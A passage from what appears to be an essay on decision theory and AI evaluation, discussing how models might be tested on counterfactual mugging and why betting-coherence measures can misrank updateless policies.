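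No published test appears to measure how current models respond to counterfactual mugging. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both named FDT every time, should favour paying if they apply the theory they endorse. But their developers have since released stronger models, and a model may endorse a theory without acting on it. As jacktlab noted, the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that drive its choices.

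A direct test would need payoffs that depend on what the model actually does in other situations. Researchers could use the card game in which Alice may show a low card to Bob. One copy of a model would play Alice many times, with low and high cards, and another copy would play Bob after studying how Alice plays. The researchers would score Alice's average loss over both kinds of card rather than the quality of each move given the card.

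The betting measures can't replace such a test. Two models could both assign heads a probability of 0.5 before Omega's toss and 0 after being told that the coin landed tails, yet one would pay Omega and the other would refuse. Both would have an incoherence ratio of zero, and no trader could guarantee a profit against either, although their policies differ in value by $4,950. A test that compares choices with stated probabilities would count paying as a mistake, because the model hands over $100 while assigning heads a probability of 0.

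A betting measure can also rank two policies in the wrong order. In an earlier example, a sponsor pays 0.30 to an updateless merchant who would buy the ship contract for 0.90 after fair weather. After foul weather, the merchant would trade at 0.30. These prices average 0.60, compared with 0.50 today, so a tester who reads them as predictions would calculate a D of 0.10 and the merchant would appear exposed to a sure loss of 9.1% of their wealth. A trader could take 0.10 from this merchant on one contract, but the merchant also has the sponsor's 0.30 and finishes 0.20 ahead in either weather. A merchant with perfectly coherent prices would only break even, with no loss to the trader and no payment from the sponsor.
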